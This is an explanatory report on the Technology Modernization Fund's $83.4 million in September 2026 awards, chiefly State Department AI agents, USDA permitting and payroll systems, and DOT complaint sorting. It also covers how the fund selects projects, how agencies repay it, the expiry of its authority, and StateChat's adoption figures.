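# The Technology Modernization Fund's $83 million for AI, permitting and payroll projects in 2026

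## The four projects and what the money buys

The Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), which Congress created in December 2017, advances money to US federal agencies to improve or replace old computer systems. Agencies must repay all or part of the money. A board of seven federal officials chooses the projects, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's buying, runs the fund day to day.

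On September 30, 2026, the fund added four projects to its website, worth about $83.4 million in total. FedScoop, a federal technology news site, reported the details two days later (Will, 2026, *New TMF investments*). The money goes to three departments. Agriculture has two of the projects, including one at its National Finance Center (NFC), which runs payroll for the department and many other agencies.

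| Agency | Purpose | Amount | Share of total | Main promised benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | AI agents for help desks, research and scenario planning | $17.3 million | 20.7% | More than 100,000 staff hours a year; time savings worth about $15 million in the first year |
| Agriculture | One platform in place of 10 environmental review systems | $10.0 million | 12.0% | 1.8 million labor hours a year; about 78% of fast-track applications processed in near real time |
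| Agriculture (NFC) | A cloud-based payroll system | $52.3 million | 62.7% | "Millions" saved for taxpayers; less risk of missed paychecks |
| Transportation | AI to sort airline complaints | $3.8 million | 4.6% | Complaint trends found up to 80% faster; response time for records requests cut by up to 75% |
| Total | | $83.4 million | 100% | |

The last column shows the fund's own forecasts. The amounts are commitments, and the fund probably hasn't transferred most of the money yet. On its page *Our investments*, the Technology Modernization Fund defines an investment amount as the total it expects to transfer in stages as the agency completes milestones. State is the furthest along. Its project started in July, and by the end of September the fund had transferred more than half of the $17.3 million.

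Payroll takes about 63% of the $83.4 million. FedScoop's headline named agentic AI and fast environmental reviews, which together total $27.3 million, about a third of the money, and covered the rest with "and more". The fund justifies replacing the old payroll system by citing a high risk of failure, rising maintenance costs and a shrinking number of programmers who know the code. It does describe the new system as "built around artificial intelligence and automation", so calling the whole $83.4 million AI money isn't false. Excluding payroll leaves $31.1 million, or 37% of the total, and even that is a generous count of the AI spending, because the environmental project is as much about merging ten systems as about adding AI to them.

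The hours each project is expected to save are not proportional to its funding. The environmental platform is supposed to free 18 times as many hours a year as the State Department's agents, for a little over half the price. Either environmental review involves an extraordinary amount of avoidable work, or the two departments counted hours differently.

The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on technology, according to *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The $83.4 million is less than 0.1 percent of that. It is more substantial relative to the fund, which had put about $1.03 billion into 68 unclassified projects by June 2025, an average of roughly $15 million each. The payroll project is more than three times that average, and the airline project is about a quarter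 of it.

### Why agencies keep old systems

GAO uses the term *legacy system* for an outdated or obsolete system that is still in use. The vendor may no longer support its hardware or software, and its security holes may be too difficult or expensive to close. About 80% of federal technology spending goes to operating and maintaining existing systems, many of them legacy systems. On a budget of $100 billion, that leaves about $20 billion for everything new.

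GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) scored 69 old systems that agencies had put forward and identified the 11 most in need of modernization, which were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight used outdated programming languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known security weaknesses. One of the 11 is a 41-year-old system at the Department of Agriculture. It may or may not be the payroll system, as GAO withholds the names to avoid helping attackers choose targets.

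Replacing such a system is a bigger job than it sounds. In the podcast *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (GAO, 2025), Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible for that work, compared the replacement to moving from a flip phone to a smartphone. The new system has to do everything the old one did, and users will want more from it. Many of the people who understood the old code have retired. Unless the agency plans how to switch off the old system, it ends up paying for both. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing three of the ten critical systems that GAO singled out in 2019.

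Yearly budgets suit this kind of work badly. Agencies have to fund the old system first, because if it stops, so do the paychecks or the tax refunds. Replacing it takes several years, and in the first year nobody can be sure of the money for the third. When Congress does not pass a full budget on time, agencies operate on stopgap funding, which restricts starting new programs. GAO (2026) found that the Defense Department had operated under stopgap funding in all but 4 of the last 49 fiscal years.

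Bafundo (2026) argues in *The Legacy IT Trap* that the government budgets for software as it does for bridges, spending a large sum at the start and reinvesting little for years afterwards. Deferred work makes the system more expensive to run, and the running costs then use up the money for small improvements, until a large and risky replacement is the only option left. Bafundo does not think age alone is the problem, and notes that some mainframes still do their job well.

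Bafundo was the fund's executive director from 2024 to 2025 and could be expected to favor a diagnosis that makes the fund the solution. The diagnosis seems right but incomplete. Only three of the 11 systems GAO examined had a complete modernization plan and two had none, and better financing does not by itself produce a plan.

### Money that comes back

The TMF is a revolving fund, which GAO (2005) defines in its budget glossary as a fund that Congress sets up to finance a cycle of businesslike operations from the money it takes in. A revolving fund typically charges for goods or services and spends the proceeds on providing more of them. The TMF instead advances money to an agency, which repays it over several years, and the board can commit the repayments to another project.

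The total amount the fund can award depends on how much agencies repay. Suppose Congress puts in $100 million. If agencies repay all of it, the board can award the same $100 million again and again. If they repay half of each round, the second round is $50 million, the third is $25 million, and the total across all rounds never exceeds $200 million.

Some evidence suggests that the cycle works. Jessie Posilkin, the fund's acting director, told a conference in August that the fund would have $200 million in the next fiscal year without further appropriations, largely because of repayments (Will, 2026, *TMF wants to ‘experiment’ with its own AI model*). Posilkin said that money had gone out to agencies, come back and gone out again, as hoped.

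TMF money appeals to agencies mostly because it stays available until they spend it, so a technology chief can plan a system replacement in steps over several years. The fund pays in stages, which allows a progress check before each further payment.

The fund cannot fix gaps in the yearly budgets that a project also depends on, and such a gap hurt an earlier payroll project. With TMF support, GSA built a first working version of NewPay, an online service meant to handle payroll, work schedules and leave across the government. It then reduced the project's scope and funding. The Technology Modernization Fund's *NewPay payroll and work schedule and leave management Software as a Service* attributes the reductions to uncertainty about when agencies would move to the new tool and a lack of appropriations in fiscal years 2019 and 2020 for planning and carrying out the move.

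### From a chatbot to an agent

Generative AI, most familiar as chatbots, produces text or other content in response to a request. Agentic AI, or an AI agent, carries out a task over several steps by using other software. GAO's *AI Agents* (2025) notes that there is no universally agreed definition of an AI agent, and treats being agentic as a matter of degree.

A request for leave shows how agentic AI differs from a chatbot. Kelly Fletcher, the State Department's chief information officer, used this example in September 2025 remarks reported in Defense One's *State Department CIO hopes agentic AI can help employees* (2025). A chatbot with access to the right records can tell an employee how much leave remains, but the employee then has to open a different system, fill in a leave slip and submit it. Fletcher wanted the AI to complete and submit the slip as well.

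GAO divides what an agent does into sensing, processing and acting. The agent would read the request and look up the leave balance. It would then check the dates against the balance and the department's rules, and work out what the form needs. Finally, it would file the slip in the leave system. If the employee has asked for five days and has only three, the agent has to change the plan or ask a question. This ability to adjust is a large part of what separates it from an ordinary form-filling script.

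An agent's errors can also be harder to catch than a chatbot's. If a chatbot gets the balance wrong, the employee may notice before acting on it, but if an agent enters the wrong dates in another system, a supervisor or the payroll office may be the first to find the error, perhaps weeks later. GAO warns that such mistakes could go undetected without enough oversight.

The State Department already has a generative AI chatbot. The fund spent $18.2 million on it, and it has reached 62,000 employees, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. The new $17.3 million is for the step Fletcher described. The fund wrote in its announcement that State's employees still have no way to link the separate systems they must use to do their jobs.

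State's project is the only one of the four that the fund presents as agentic. At Agriculture, AI will identify the applications that qualify for the fastest environmental review. At Transportation, it will categorize complaints, find duplicates and pull out public records. These tasks are mostly sorting and searching, and as the fund describes them, neither system has to devise a plan and carry it out across other people's software.

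Legacy systems also limit what AI agents can do. An agent can file a leave slip only if the leave system has a safe way to let other software in, and systems from the 1970s and 1980s often do not. In its July 2026 call for AI proposals, the Technology Modernization Fund (2026) listed as one obstacle that agencies' systems for case management, payments and other services are not ready for AI agents. The call accordingly offered money for preparing data and infrastructure, as well as for testing AI tools and deploying them at full scale. In that light, a payroll replacement fits on a list of AI projects better than it first appears to.

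### Why these four

In July the fund asked for "shovel-ready" projects and said that proposals received before July 24 could be ready for announcement by September 30, the day the four were announced. FedScoop presents them as a response to that call for AI and permitting projects. The call cannot fully explain State's project, which was under way in July, soon after the call went out. The board probably already had State's proposal by then.

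Speaking in August, before the names were public, Posilkin called the new projects "pretty consistent" with earlier work, which in Posilkin's view reflected "a huge unaddressed market for making improvements to federal technology". The fund's record supports that description. State's AI agents follow its chatbot, Transportation is adding AI to a complaint system that the fund has backed since 2023, and Agriculture already had five projects on the fund's list of investments before the announcement. It is hard to tell from outside whether the board is being prudent or following habit. Returning to agencies it knows reduces the board's risk but leaves less money for agencies it has never funded.

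Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer and a member of the TMF Board, was more specific, praising the environmental platform for bringing Agriculture's agencies together and "solving common problems commonly" when each might have bought its own system. Posilkin likewise called the NFC "a true shared service" and the chance to invest in it a "(niche/nerdy) dream come true". Sharing systems is a good rationale for both Agriculture projects but a poor one for Transportation's, because the complaint system serves one office. The Agriculture projects account for three-quarters of the money, so most of the September spending is better described as an investment in systems shared between agencies than as an investment in AI.

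Posilkin wrote after the announcement that there was more to come "in the quarter ahead". But the stopgap package extended the fund's authority to make new investments only until December 11, 2026, so the fund has less than a full quarter to make them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

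## How the fund chooses projects and gets its money back

The phases in the Technology Modernization Fund's *Our process* add up to a normal wait of 24 to 36 weeks from first idea to funding decision. On December 5, 2026, the fund had six days left to make new investments. Any project it announces before the deadline almost certainly began as a proposal months ago, and an agency with a new idea needs Congress to allow investments after then.

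### Who decides

The Modernizing Government Technology Act, a 2017 law passed as part of a larger defense bill, set up the fund as a Treasury account for improving federal technology and cybersecurity (U.S. Code, *Establishment of Technology Modernization Fund and Board*).

GAO describes how the act divides the work. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, writes the fund's rules. The TMF Board evaluates proposals, recommends which to fund and monitors the funded projects. GSA's administrator signs an agreement with each agency and releases the money. A program office inside GSA helps agencies write their proposals and tracks the projects. The office has a staff of eight, Will reported in August, and Posilkin called it a "tiny team".

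OMB influences both the board's decisions and the release of money. The federal chief information officer, who chairs the board, works at OMB. OMB's budget examiners also review every repayment plan before the board's final vote, and they must agree before GSA transfers any money. A project that the board likes can still go unfunded if the examiners doubt that the agency can repay.

The law reserves one of the board's seven voting seats for the federal chief information officer, one for a senior GSA official and one for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The other four go to federal employees with expertise in areas such as software development, financial management and purchasing. Terms last one year and can be renewed up to four times.

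Four people joined the fund's board in September 2026, according to *TMF adds new board members from DOJ, EPA, GSA, OMB* (Will, 2026). Carter Farmer, chief information officer of the Environmental Protection Agency, became a voting member. Nikki Collier of the Justice Department, Thomas Flagg of OMB and Jeffrey Post of GSA became alternates, who vote only when the board would otherwise lack a quorum. David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, stayed on. The board had no chair while it was deciding on its new investments, because Greg Barbaccia had left the government at the end of August. By October 2, Farmer was the pick for federal chief information officer, a job that includes chairing the board and would leave Farmer's new seat open.

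### One proposal from start to finish

An agency that wants money from the fund can fill in an interest form at any time of year. If the idea seems to fit, the agency writes a short initial project proposal on a standard template, with help from the program office and OMB. Federal News Network reported that in the fund's early years, the program office usually went through two rounds of review with an agency, and sometimes four or five. The board then votes on whether to invite a full proposal. This first phase takes 6 to 16 weeks.

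The full proposal takes another 18 to 20. The agency attends workshops, breaks the project into milestones and estimates its costs and savings, and its chief financial officer's staff must agree with the estimates. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Funding & repayment* (2025) requires the agency to name the accounts it will repay from and any cuts it will make elsewhere, and does not allow it to plan on repaying by asking for a bigger budget. After a rehearsal with the program office, the agency pitches the project to the board, which takes its final vote.

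The Technology Modernization Fund's *Agency & project fit* lists a high repayment rate first among the things the board looks for, and describes competitive projects as costing less than $25 million and taking no more than three years. The board also wants agency employees, not contractors, in charge. Most investments are under $40 million. The $52.3 million payroll project exceeds both dollar figures, so the board must have treated it as an exception.

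If the board votes yes, GSA and the agency sign an agreement that legally requires the agency to repay an agreed amount. They also notify Congress and announce the project, and the agency then receives its first installment of funding.

The board reviews the project regularly and votes on each further installment. If the project is in trouble, the board can recommend changing the agreement or ask GSA to withhold money. Agencies also hand back money they have not used. OMB's fiscal 2026 apportionment, which controls how much of the fund is available and when, includes about $16.8 million in unused money from three agencies, most of it from the Office of Personnel Management. That money would have been harder to recover if the agencies had received their full awards at the start.

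An agency's first payment is due within 12 months of a transfer, or six months after the project ends if that comes sooner, and the agency should finish paying within five years of the first transfer. The agency in the example could therefore start repaying the fund while it is still paying to run both the old system and the new one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology received $10 million for a project on AI model evaluation that began in July 2024. By March 2026 it had made 20% of its repayment, while about $4.2 million of the $10 million was still uncommitted, according to the Technology Modernization Fund.

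The fund has little leverage over an agency that fails to pay. GSA's administrator and the head of the agency try to settle the matter, and if they can't, they ask OMB's director to mediate. The repayment guidance doesn't mention a penalty. But OMB strongly influences every agency's budget request, which probably matters more than a late fee would.

### The calls of July 2026

In July 2026 the fund set out to complete most of this process in under three months. On July 9 Posilkin announced two calls for proposals, one for permitting technology and one for adopting AI, and gave agencies 15 days to submit initial proposals. The fund aimed to announce the winners on September 30, the day its authority to invest was then due to end. "This call is moving fast, partly out of necessity," Posilkin wrote in a post quoted in FedScoop's *TMF wants to fund AI, faster permitting tech projects*.

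The permitting call was for agencies carrying out the White House's plan for permitting technology. The Technology Modernization Fund sought projects that fill less visible gaps, such as merging the old systems of several bureaus, much as Agriculture proposes to do. It arranged for OMB and two federal bodies that work on environmental review and permitting to coordinate their reviews of the proposals. Applicants had to list any other money they were using, and the fund favored those that planned to repay in full.

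The AI call had three tracks, and experts in modernization and federal AI were to vet the proposals before the board saw them:

- **Prepare** covered the groundwork, such as cleaning up data or upgrading core systems so that AI tools can use them.
- **Pilot** was for experiments with new tools, using artificial data or real data in an isolated environment.
- **Produce** was for putting AI into daily work, for example to route tasks or manage cases, or for extending an existing tool to a whole agency.

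The Transportation Department's complaint-sorting project fits the Produce call well. The payroll project could pass as a Prepare project, but it did not need to fit either call because the Technology Modernization Fund's *2026 Call for Proposals* (2026) said that all other ideas remained welcome.

State's project, already under way in July, is the hardest to connect to the calls. The fund tells agencies to expect their first money seven or eight months after the initial proposal. On that timetable, State would have applied in November or December 2025. If the project had come from the AI call, State would have had to submit a proposal, win two votes, get OMB's agreement and sign a contract with GSA in about three weeks, which is very unlikely. More likely, the fund had already approved or nearly approved the project and announced it with the others because it suited the theme.

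The other three may also have had a head start. The September 30 announcement came only 68 days after the July 24 deadline, about half the time the fund usually allows for the full-proposal phase alone. By then, the Office of Personnel Management had also reviewed and endorsed the payroll plan, which would be hard to arrange in one summer. The calls probably sped up decisions and brought in some new proposals, but they are weaker evidence that agencies can design sound projects from scratch in a few weeks.

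### Where the money came from

Congress has funded the TMF unevenly, and the repayment rules have loosened and tightened along with the money.

| Fiscal year | Money from Congress | Repayment policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $100 million | Full repayment within five years, plus a fee |
| 2019–2020 | $25 million a year | Same |
| 2021 | $25 million, plus $1 billion in pandemic relief | Partial or minimal repayment allowed; no fee on new projects |
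| 2022 | None | GAO confirms that agencies may repay less than the full amount |
| 2023 | $50 million | No change |
| 2024 | None; $100 million taken back | At least 50%, with exceptions |
| 2025 | None | Priority for full repayment |
| 2026 | $5 million | Same |

By the end of fiscal 2025, Congress had put a net $1.125 billion into the fund. Even after the later cut, about 80% of that came from the American Rescue Plan Act, the pandemic relief law passed in March 2021. Before that act, the fund had received $175 million in four years.

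The $200 million that Posilkin says is available is close to the $198 million that OMB's apportionment set aside for new projects in fiscal 2026. The apportionment also lists about $86.3 million in expected collections for the year, which OMB had not yet released for use. Subtracting the $83.4 million for the September projects from the $198 million and adding the expected collections gives $200.9 million, almost exactly what Posilkin expects the fund to have next year. This calculation assumes that no other new projects drew on the money. At the current rate of repayment, the fund could support roughly one round of September's size each year without new money from Congress.

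The appropriations are now too small to change that. The draft spending bill for fiscal 2027 gives the fund $5 million, the same as Congress provided for 2026. The program office costs about $5.3 million a year, so the appropriation roughly covers the office and leaves nothing to invest. GSA used to charge agencies a fee toward the office's costs but stopped doing so for new projects in March 2021. By January 2025 it had collected only $2.3 million in fees, against operating costs of $21.2 million through the end of 2024.

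### How much agencies have to repay

OMB's original 2018 rules required agencies to repay the full amount whether or not a project saved money. With $1 billion to distribute and federal networks under attack, OMB relaxed the rules in May 2021. Agencies could then apply to make a partial repayment of at least 25%, or a minimal repayment of less than that, according to GAO.

The law directs agencies to reimburse the fund, so it was unclear whether they could repay less than the full amount. In a 2022 legal decision, *Office of Management and Budget/General Services Administration*, GAO concluded that OMB and GSA could accept partial repayment because the law tells them to set repayment at a level that keeps the fund solvent. GAO also concluded that they could not waive repayment altogether. The law sets no minimum, so the rate within those limits is a matter of policy. In February 2024, GSA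 set a floor of 50%, with exceptions that needed approval from both GSA and OMB.

In May 2025, GSA announced that it would give priority to full repayment. In GSA's *TMF Strengthens Longevity Through Enhanced Repayment Model*, Barbaccia, then the board's chair, says the change turns "a finite appropriation" into something lasting. The policy still allows partial repayment where a project meets an urgent need and the agency can't easily turn the benefits into savings.

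The repayment rate affects how much the fund can invest in later projects. Suppose the agency with the $10 million project repays in five equal yearly installments. At a 100% rate, it pays $2 million a year, and after five years the board has the full $10 million to invest again. At 50%, it pays $1 million a year, and the board gets $5 million back. If the board reinvests each round of repayments on the same terms, then after 15 years at full repayment the original $10 million has financed $30 million of projects, and the board still has $10 million. At 50%, it has financed $17.5 million of projects, and the board has $1.25 million left.

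Inflation slightly reduces the fund's purchasing power even when an agency repays in full. At 3% inflation a year, the five payments of $2 million, which total $10 million, would be worth about $9.2 million in today's money.

An agency that repays 50% of an advance in effect receives the other half as a grant. That can be reasonable when a project benefits the public but doesn't save the agency money. A security upgrade, for example, may prevent a disastrous breach without lowering any contract cost. GAO found that 37 of the fund's 68 unclassified projects expected no cost savings. A full-repayment rule favors projects that cut an agency's own spending, such as replacing an expensive old system. It suits State's AI agents less well because their main promised benefit is saving staff time. Time saved at a help desk produces no money to repay GSA unless the department also spends less on something.

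An agency with the legal power to charge other agencies can also use TMF money to build a shared system and repay the fund from the fees those agencies pay. It still owes the money if the fees fall short. This arrangement could suit the NFC's payroll system, but it would pass part of the cost and some of the risk to the agencies that use the system.

### An authority that keeps expiring

Even when the fund has money, it needs authority from Congress to invest in new projects. That authority expired on December 12, 2025, which made up to $200 million harder to use, according to the Washington Examiner's *To fix federal IT, we need the Technology Modernization Fund* (2026). Congress revived it more than a month later, in early 2026, but only until September 30.

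On September 2, the president signed a stopgap spending law that extended the fund and its board again, to December 11. The Senate passed it by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (Smith, 2026). Those margins are weak evidence of support for the TMF, which was a small item in a bill to keep the whole government open. By December 5, no sign of a further extension had appeared in the news.

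A lapse would not cancel the four September projects. The trade news site MeriTalk explained before the September deadline that the fund would keep overseeing its existing investments. Agencies would also keep making repayments, which would stay in the account until Congress let the board invest them again.

Supporters want a longer extension, and the main bill that would provide one is the *Modernizing Government Technology Reform Act* (H.R. 2985 in the House and S. 3306 in the Senate). In *Pass S.3306/H.R.2985*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, called the bill bipartisan and commonsense and urged Congress to pass it. An earlier version passed the House in May 2024 and reached the full Senate's calendar on December 19, about two weeks before that Congress ended. Posilkin said in August that other bills under discussion could extend the fund to 2032 and beyond.

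The timetable is the best argument for a long extension. The stopgap law extended the fund's authority by just over ten weeks, but a full proposal alone takes 18 to 20 weeks. Extensions that short mostly help agencies that already have a proposal under way. Like the July calls, they also reward haste in a program meant to pay for the careful replacement of systems that agencies are afraid to switch off. A fund that lends over five years cannot plan how to reinvest its money when its authority lasts only a few months at a time.

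Congress has had reasons to hesitate. Nextgov/FCW's *House passes TMF reauthorization bill* (2024) reports that Representative Nancy Mace, speaking in support of the earlier bill, complained that the fund had "strayed from the original congressional intent" and did not consistently make agencies repay. That bill would have required agencies to cover administrative costs and to repay enough to keep the fund running until it expired. Savings have also been slow to appear, reaching $13.5 million by June 2025 out of more than $1 billion expected. Congress may also hesitate because a board of executive branch officials chooses the projects and Congress gets a notice, whereas appropriators usually decide each year what an agency can spend.

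The May 2025 policy addresses much of Mace's complaint, but GSA and OMB could reverse it as easily as they adopted it. A repayment standard written into law would give Congress firmer assurance, and it would be sensible to require one in exchange for multiyear authority. The standard would need an exception for security work and other projects that don't pay for themselves, or the fund would gradually stop financing them.

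Extending the fund without new money would only let the board keep reinvesting what agencies repay. Posilkin has called $200 million "quite the drop in the bucket" given the scale of the government's technology problems, and has argued for a significant new investment from Congress.

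## State Department: AI agents for help desks and policy work

The State Department's $17.3 million project covers three kinds of AI agent. Some will handle help-desk requests, some will help policy teams with research and scenario planning, and employees will build others for themselves. The fund promises that a person will review "every automated decision", according to Will. That review will be much easier for some agents than for others.

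### What the agents are for

An internal help desk handles routine problems such as a locked account or a laptop that won't connect. An agent could unlock the account and pass unusual cases to the staff. State is also merging its help desks as part of a 2026 plan by Kelly Fletcher, its chief information officer, to consolidate and standardize basic technology services, according to MeriTalk. Merging help desks should save staff time even without AI, so it will be hard to tell how much of any saving comes from the agents.

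Scenario planning means working out in advance how a situation might develop. A policy team might want to know what would happen if a country closed a border crossing. An agent could search diplomatic cables, the formal reports that embassies send to Washington, for earlier closures and draft several possible outcomes with evidence for each. A reviewer can check the cables the agent cites, but can't find an important one it missed without repeating the search. State produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, according to the Technology Modernization Fund, so reviewers are unlikely to repeat the search often.

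Amy Ritualo, State's acting chief data and AI officer, said in April 2026 that agents might stress-test policies but would not make foreign policy decisions (FedScoop, *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’*, 2026). That limit is not entirely clear, because an agent that drafts the only options a team considers has already made part of the decision.

State Department employees have already begun building their own AI tools. By January 2026, the department had launched custom GPTs, versions of its chatbot that users set up for a particular job. Isabel Rioja-Scott, who directs AI workforce enablement at State, said missions were designing their own solutions but the department still needed to write "rules of the road", according to FedScoop's *State Department is gearing up to ‘roll out agentic AI’*. The State Department's *Department of State Generative AI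 Playbook* (2026), a guide for other agencies, reports more than 120 projects by builders on the department's AI platform, including tools for managing crises.

These staff-built agents may be the hardest of the three to supervise. Diplomats change posts every two or three years, so the person who built an agent may have left by the time it starts making mistakes. A central team can review one help-desk agent thoroughly, but not hundreds of small ones.

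### One leave request, step by step

Fletcher's example of an agent that files a leave slip is simple enough to follow from start to finish. State's design may differ, but any agent that files leave slips has to complete roughly the same steps.

Suppose an employee asks for the week of December 14 off. The agent first has to identify the employee. It should use the login, because a search by name could bring up someone else's record. If it picks the wrong record, the rest of its work will be wrong too.

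Smith (2026), in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*, describes FAMsearch, a tool that uses the department's Foreign Affairs Manual and Handbook to answer questions. It now runs in the background of StateChat, the department's chatbot. Government Executive's *State Department hopes to use agentic AI to assist employee tasks* (2025) reports Fletcher's example of an employee who needs to take a cat to Conakry, Guinea. The chatbot lists the passages in State's policies that explain how to move a cat, and the employee can open the text or ask for a summary.

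Looking up the text is safer than relying on the AI model's training data, but the agent may still find an outdated copy. If the lookup fails, the model may answer from its training data. In March 2026 State replaced the model behind StateChat with one whose training data ended in May 2024, about a year earlier than the old model's, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). The new model's training data would not include a 2025 change to a leave rule, so the model would have to look the rule up.

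Next, the agent reads the leave balance from a different system. The balance may not yet reflect days the employee booked yesterday. The agent compares the balance with the dates, chooses a type of leave and drafts the slip.

At this point the agent has only read records and prepared a draft, so this is the best time for the employee to check its work. The employee knows which week they requested and whether it was for vacation or a medical appointment, and can correct the draft in a few seconds.

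After the employee confirms, the agent submits the slip, which requires permission only to create a pending request for that employee. Programmers may find it easier to give the agent one account that can edit anyone's leave, but then a mix-up over names could cancel a stranger's vacation, and a malicious instruction hidden in a document could do more damage. Even with the right permissions, the agent may lose its connection before the leave system confirms the request, try again and book the week twice.

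The supervisor then approves or refuses the leave, and the system should deduct the days only after approval. A log should record what the agent read, what it changed and who approved it. Ritualo said State wants to monitor what decisions an agent makes and why, and wants employees to understand that they are responsible for the resulting actions.

Leave is an easy case for human review because both reviewers already know what the answer should look like. Ritualo's example, a diplomat's move to a new post, is much harder. It can involve a spouse, schools and pets, and it spans dozens of systems. If a move took 30 steps and an agent got each one right 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would complete only about 74% of moves without a mistake. Somebody would have to find the errors in the rest, and a single approval at the end would probably miss some of them.

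### How StateChat grew

State already has experience introducing AI to a large, cautious workforce. In May 2024 the fund awarded the department $18.2 million for what MeriTalk reported was its first project driven by generative AI. The money paid for StateChat and the secure platform it runs on, which were meant to help diplomats get through cables, news reports and trade analyses faster.

Posilkin, now the fund's acting director, was skeptical at first because State's data is so sensitive. By August 2026, Posilkin was calling State's small pilots and extensive testing the "exact approach you want to see", Will reported.

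According to the State Department, the first version of the chatbot allowed each of about 150 testers one conversation, which was deleted after 24 hours. The chatbot took hours to process an uploaded document and had no connection to the department's internal systems. Testers soon said they needed better document uploads and access to State's own data.

That access required approval at the "High" level of the federal information security rules, which took about a year to get. The approval let StateChat draw on cables, internal reports and files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. Without it, StateChat could have used only nonsensitive material and would have been much less useful to diplomats.

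The number of users grew from 150 to 8,000 during five months of broader testing. It reached 23,000 by the end of the first quarter after launch, between 45,000 and 50,000 in September 2025, and more than 62,000 by June 2026. Fletcher attributed much of this growth to training, and admitted having "wildly underestimated" how much training people would need. A year after the launch, employees were still asking whether they were allowed to use the tool.

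In June 2025 State told staff that it would also use StateChat to help pick members of the panels that decide on promotions and moves, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025). This work affects careers more than summarizing news reports does, and an officer who misses a promotion might reasonably ask how the software helped choose the panel.

The fund has transferred the full $18.2 million, and State has made 40% of its repayment, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Increasing diplomacy through generative AI*. The fund lists no schedule delay or cost overrun.

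### Do the usage figures add up?

The fund says StateChat has reached 62,000 employees "at 98% adoption across global posts". Those employees make up 77.5% of the department's workforce of 80,000. The 98% refers to locations, as Ritualo said that staff were using the chatbot in more than 98% of the department's 270 missions and posts. An embassy with one user could count the same as an embassy where everybody uses it.

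The fund's estimates of time saved are further apart:

| Published figure | Hours saved in a year |
|---|---|
| 2 hours a week, if it applies to all 62,000 users | About 6.4 million |
| Projection for 2026 | Nearly 2 million |
| 20,000 hours a week across the top uses | About 1 million |

The last two can both be true if the top uses account for a little over half of the savings. The first fits the projection only if about 19,000 people, or 31% of users, save two hours every week of the year and everyone else saves nothing. More likely, the two-hour average describes regular users, while the 62,000 includes people who tried the chatbot and rarely go back. If so, the fund was right not to multiply two hours by every user, and its projection is more careful than its headline figures suggest.

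The underlying data are still weak. State surveyed users between August 26 and September 26, 2025. About 3,700 employees started the survey, and 2,706 gave enough answers to analyze, around 5% or 6% of users at the time. Participation was voluntary, and people who like a tool are probably more willing to answer questions about it. Smith reports that State said the results were not suitable for statistical inference, so they can't support an estimate for the whole workforce.

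The 2025 survey found an average saving of 1.6 hours per week per task. The fund's two hours may be that number rounded up, which would add 25% to the savings, or may come from a later survey of what the fund calls the "upgraded tool". The fund also reports that 96% of users would recommend StateChat, the same percentage as in the 2025 survey, which suggests a common source. But someone who uses StateChat for several tasks could save more than two hours a week.

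Among regular users, 90% reported saving time. The rest cited the quality of the answers, the time spent checking them, and poor connections to the systems they already use. Agents could help with those connections, but they might increase the time spent checking, since an employee has to check what an agent did as well as what it wrote.

State's playbook recommends measuring impact through surveys and focus groups, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026). These methods are good for finding out why people dislike a tool but poor for measuring hours saved, because few people know how long a memo would have taken them without help.

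### From chatbot to agents

State went from describing the AI agents it wanted to having a funded project in less than a year. In September 2025, Fletcher wanted a single chatbot to provide access to the department's administrative functions, with other agents grouped by mission. In a strategy released on September 30, State added crisis response and foreign aid oversight to its list of uses for agents, according to MeriTalk. It also promised tools that would let staff build their own solutions with little programming.

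"We're going to roll out agentic AI," Fletcher said in early 2026. State planned to "slap AI agents on top of older systems to buy us some time" while it fixed the most expensive and fragile systems first. That order makes sense if State does replace the old systems. But each agent built on an old system will stop working when the department switches that system off, which could become a reason to keep it.

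On April 14, 2026, Ritualo described the department as still "at an exploration stage" and spoke mostly about guardrails and finding out where agents would be most useful. State had probably already applied for the money by then, and the fund's project was under way three months later. State could still have been exploring in April if it knew it wanted agents but had not yet decided how to control them.

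The most concrete evidence comes from a test that Ray Romano, a cyber threat official at State, described in May. In an isolated test environment, an agent sorted through malware on a thumb drive in 25 minutes, a task that would take a person four days, according to FedScoop's *State Department is testing agentic AI to ‘buy back time’ for workers* (2026). FedScoop calculated that the agent was more than 75 times faster, which is correct if the four days are eight-hour working days.

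Romano also wanted to know the error rate, and State was checking the agent's results against analyses its staff had already finished. This is a much better method than a survey because it measures time and mistakes on the same work. But Romano did not give the error rate, and without it the speed is weak evidence that the agent is useful. If an agent finishes in 25 minutes but overlooks one dangerous file, the harm to the department may far outweigh the four days saved. State had not yet added the agent to its analysts' normal work.

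Malware analysis is not one of the three uses in the fund's announcement, so the result is little evidence of how well a help-desk agent will perform. The method would be easy to apply to help desks, though. State could run an agent on thousands of closed tickets and compare its solutions with the staff's before letting it change anything.

### The people State let go

Critics doubt that State still has the people to do this work. On July 11, 2025, the department began laying off 1,107 civil servants and 246 foreign service officers in domestic posts, as part of a reorganization that would remove nearly 3,000 employees, according to Bloomberg's *State Department Starts Laying Off 1,300 Staff in Major Purge* (2025). FedScoop reported that the layoffs cut more people in science and technology bureaus than the department's earlier notices had suggested. Matthew Graviss, the chief data and AI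 officer when StateChat won its funding, had left in February 2025.

*Tech Diplomacy, Interrupted*, an essay by a former State employee, argues that the department wants agentic AI but "fired anyone who may know what that means". Its main example is the Bureau for Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which ran a popular technology course for diplomats and sponsored fellowships in the field before State dismantled it.

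That example supports only part of the argument. The bureau mostly worked on technology in foreign policy, such as undersea cables and responses to cyberattacks, and according to the playbook, a different office, the Center for Analytics, built StateChat. The chatbot gained at least 12,000 users between September 2025 and June 2026, after the layoffs, so State can evidently still run and expand it.

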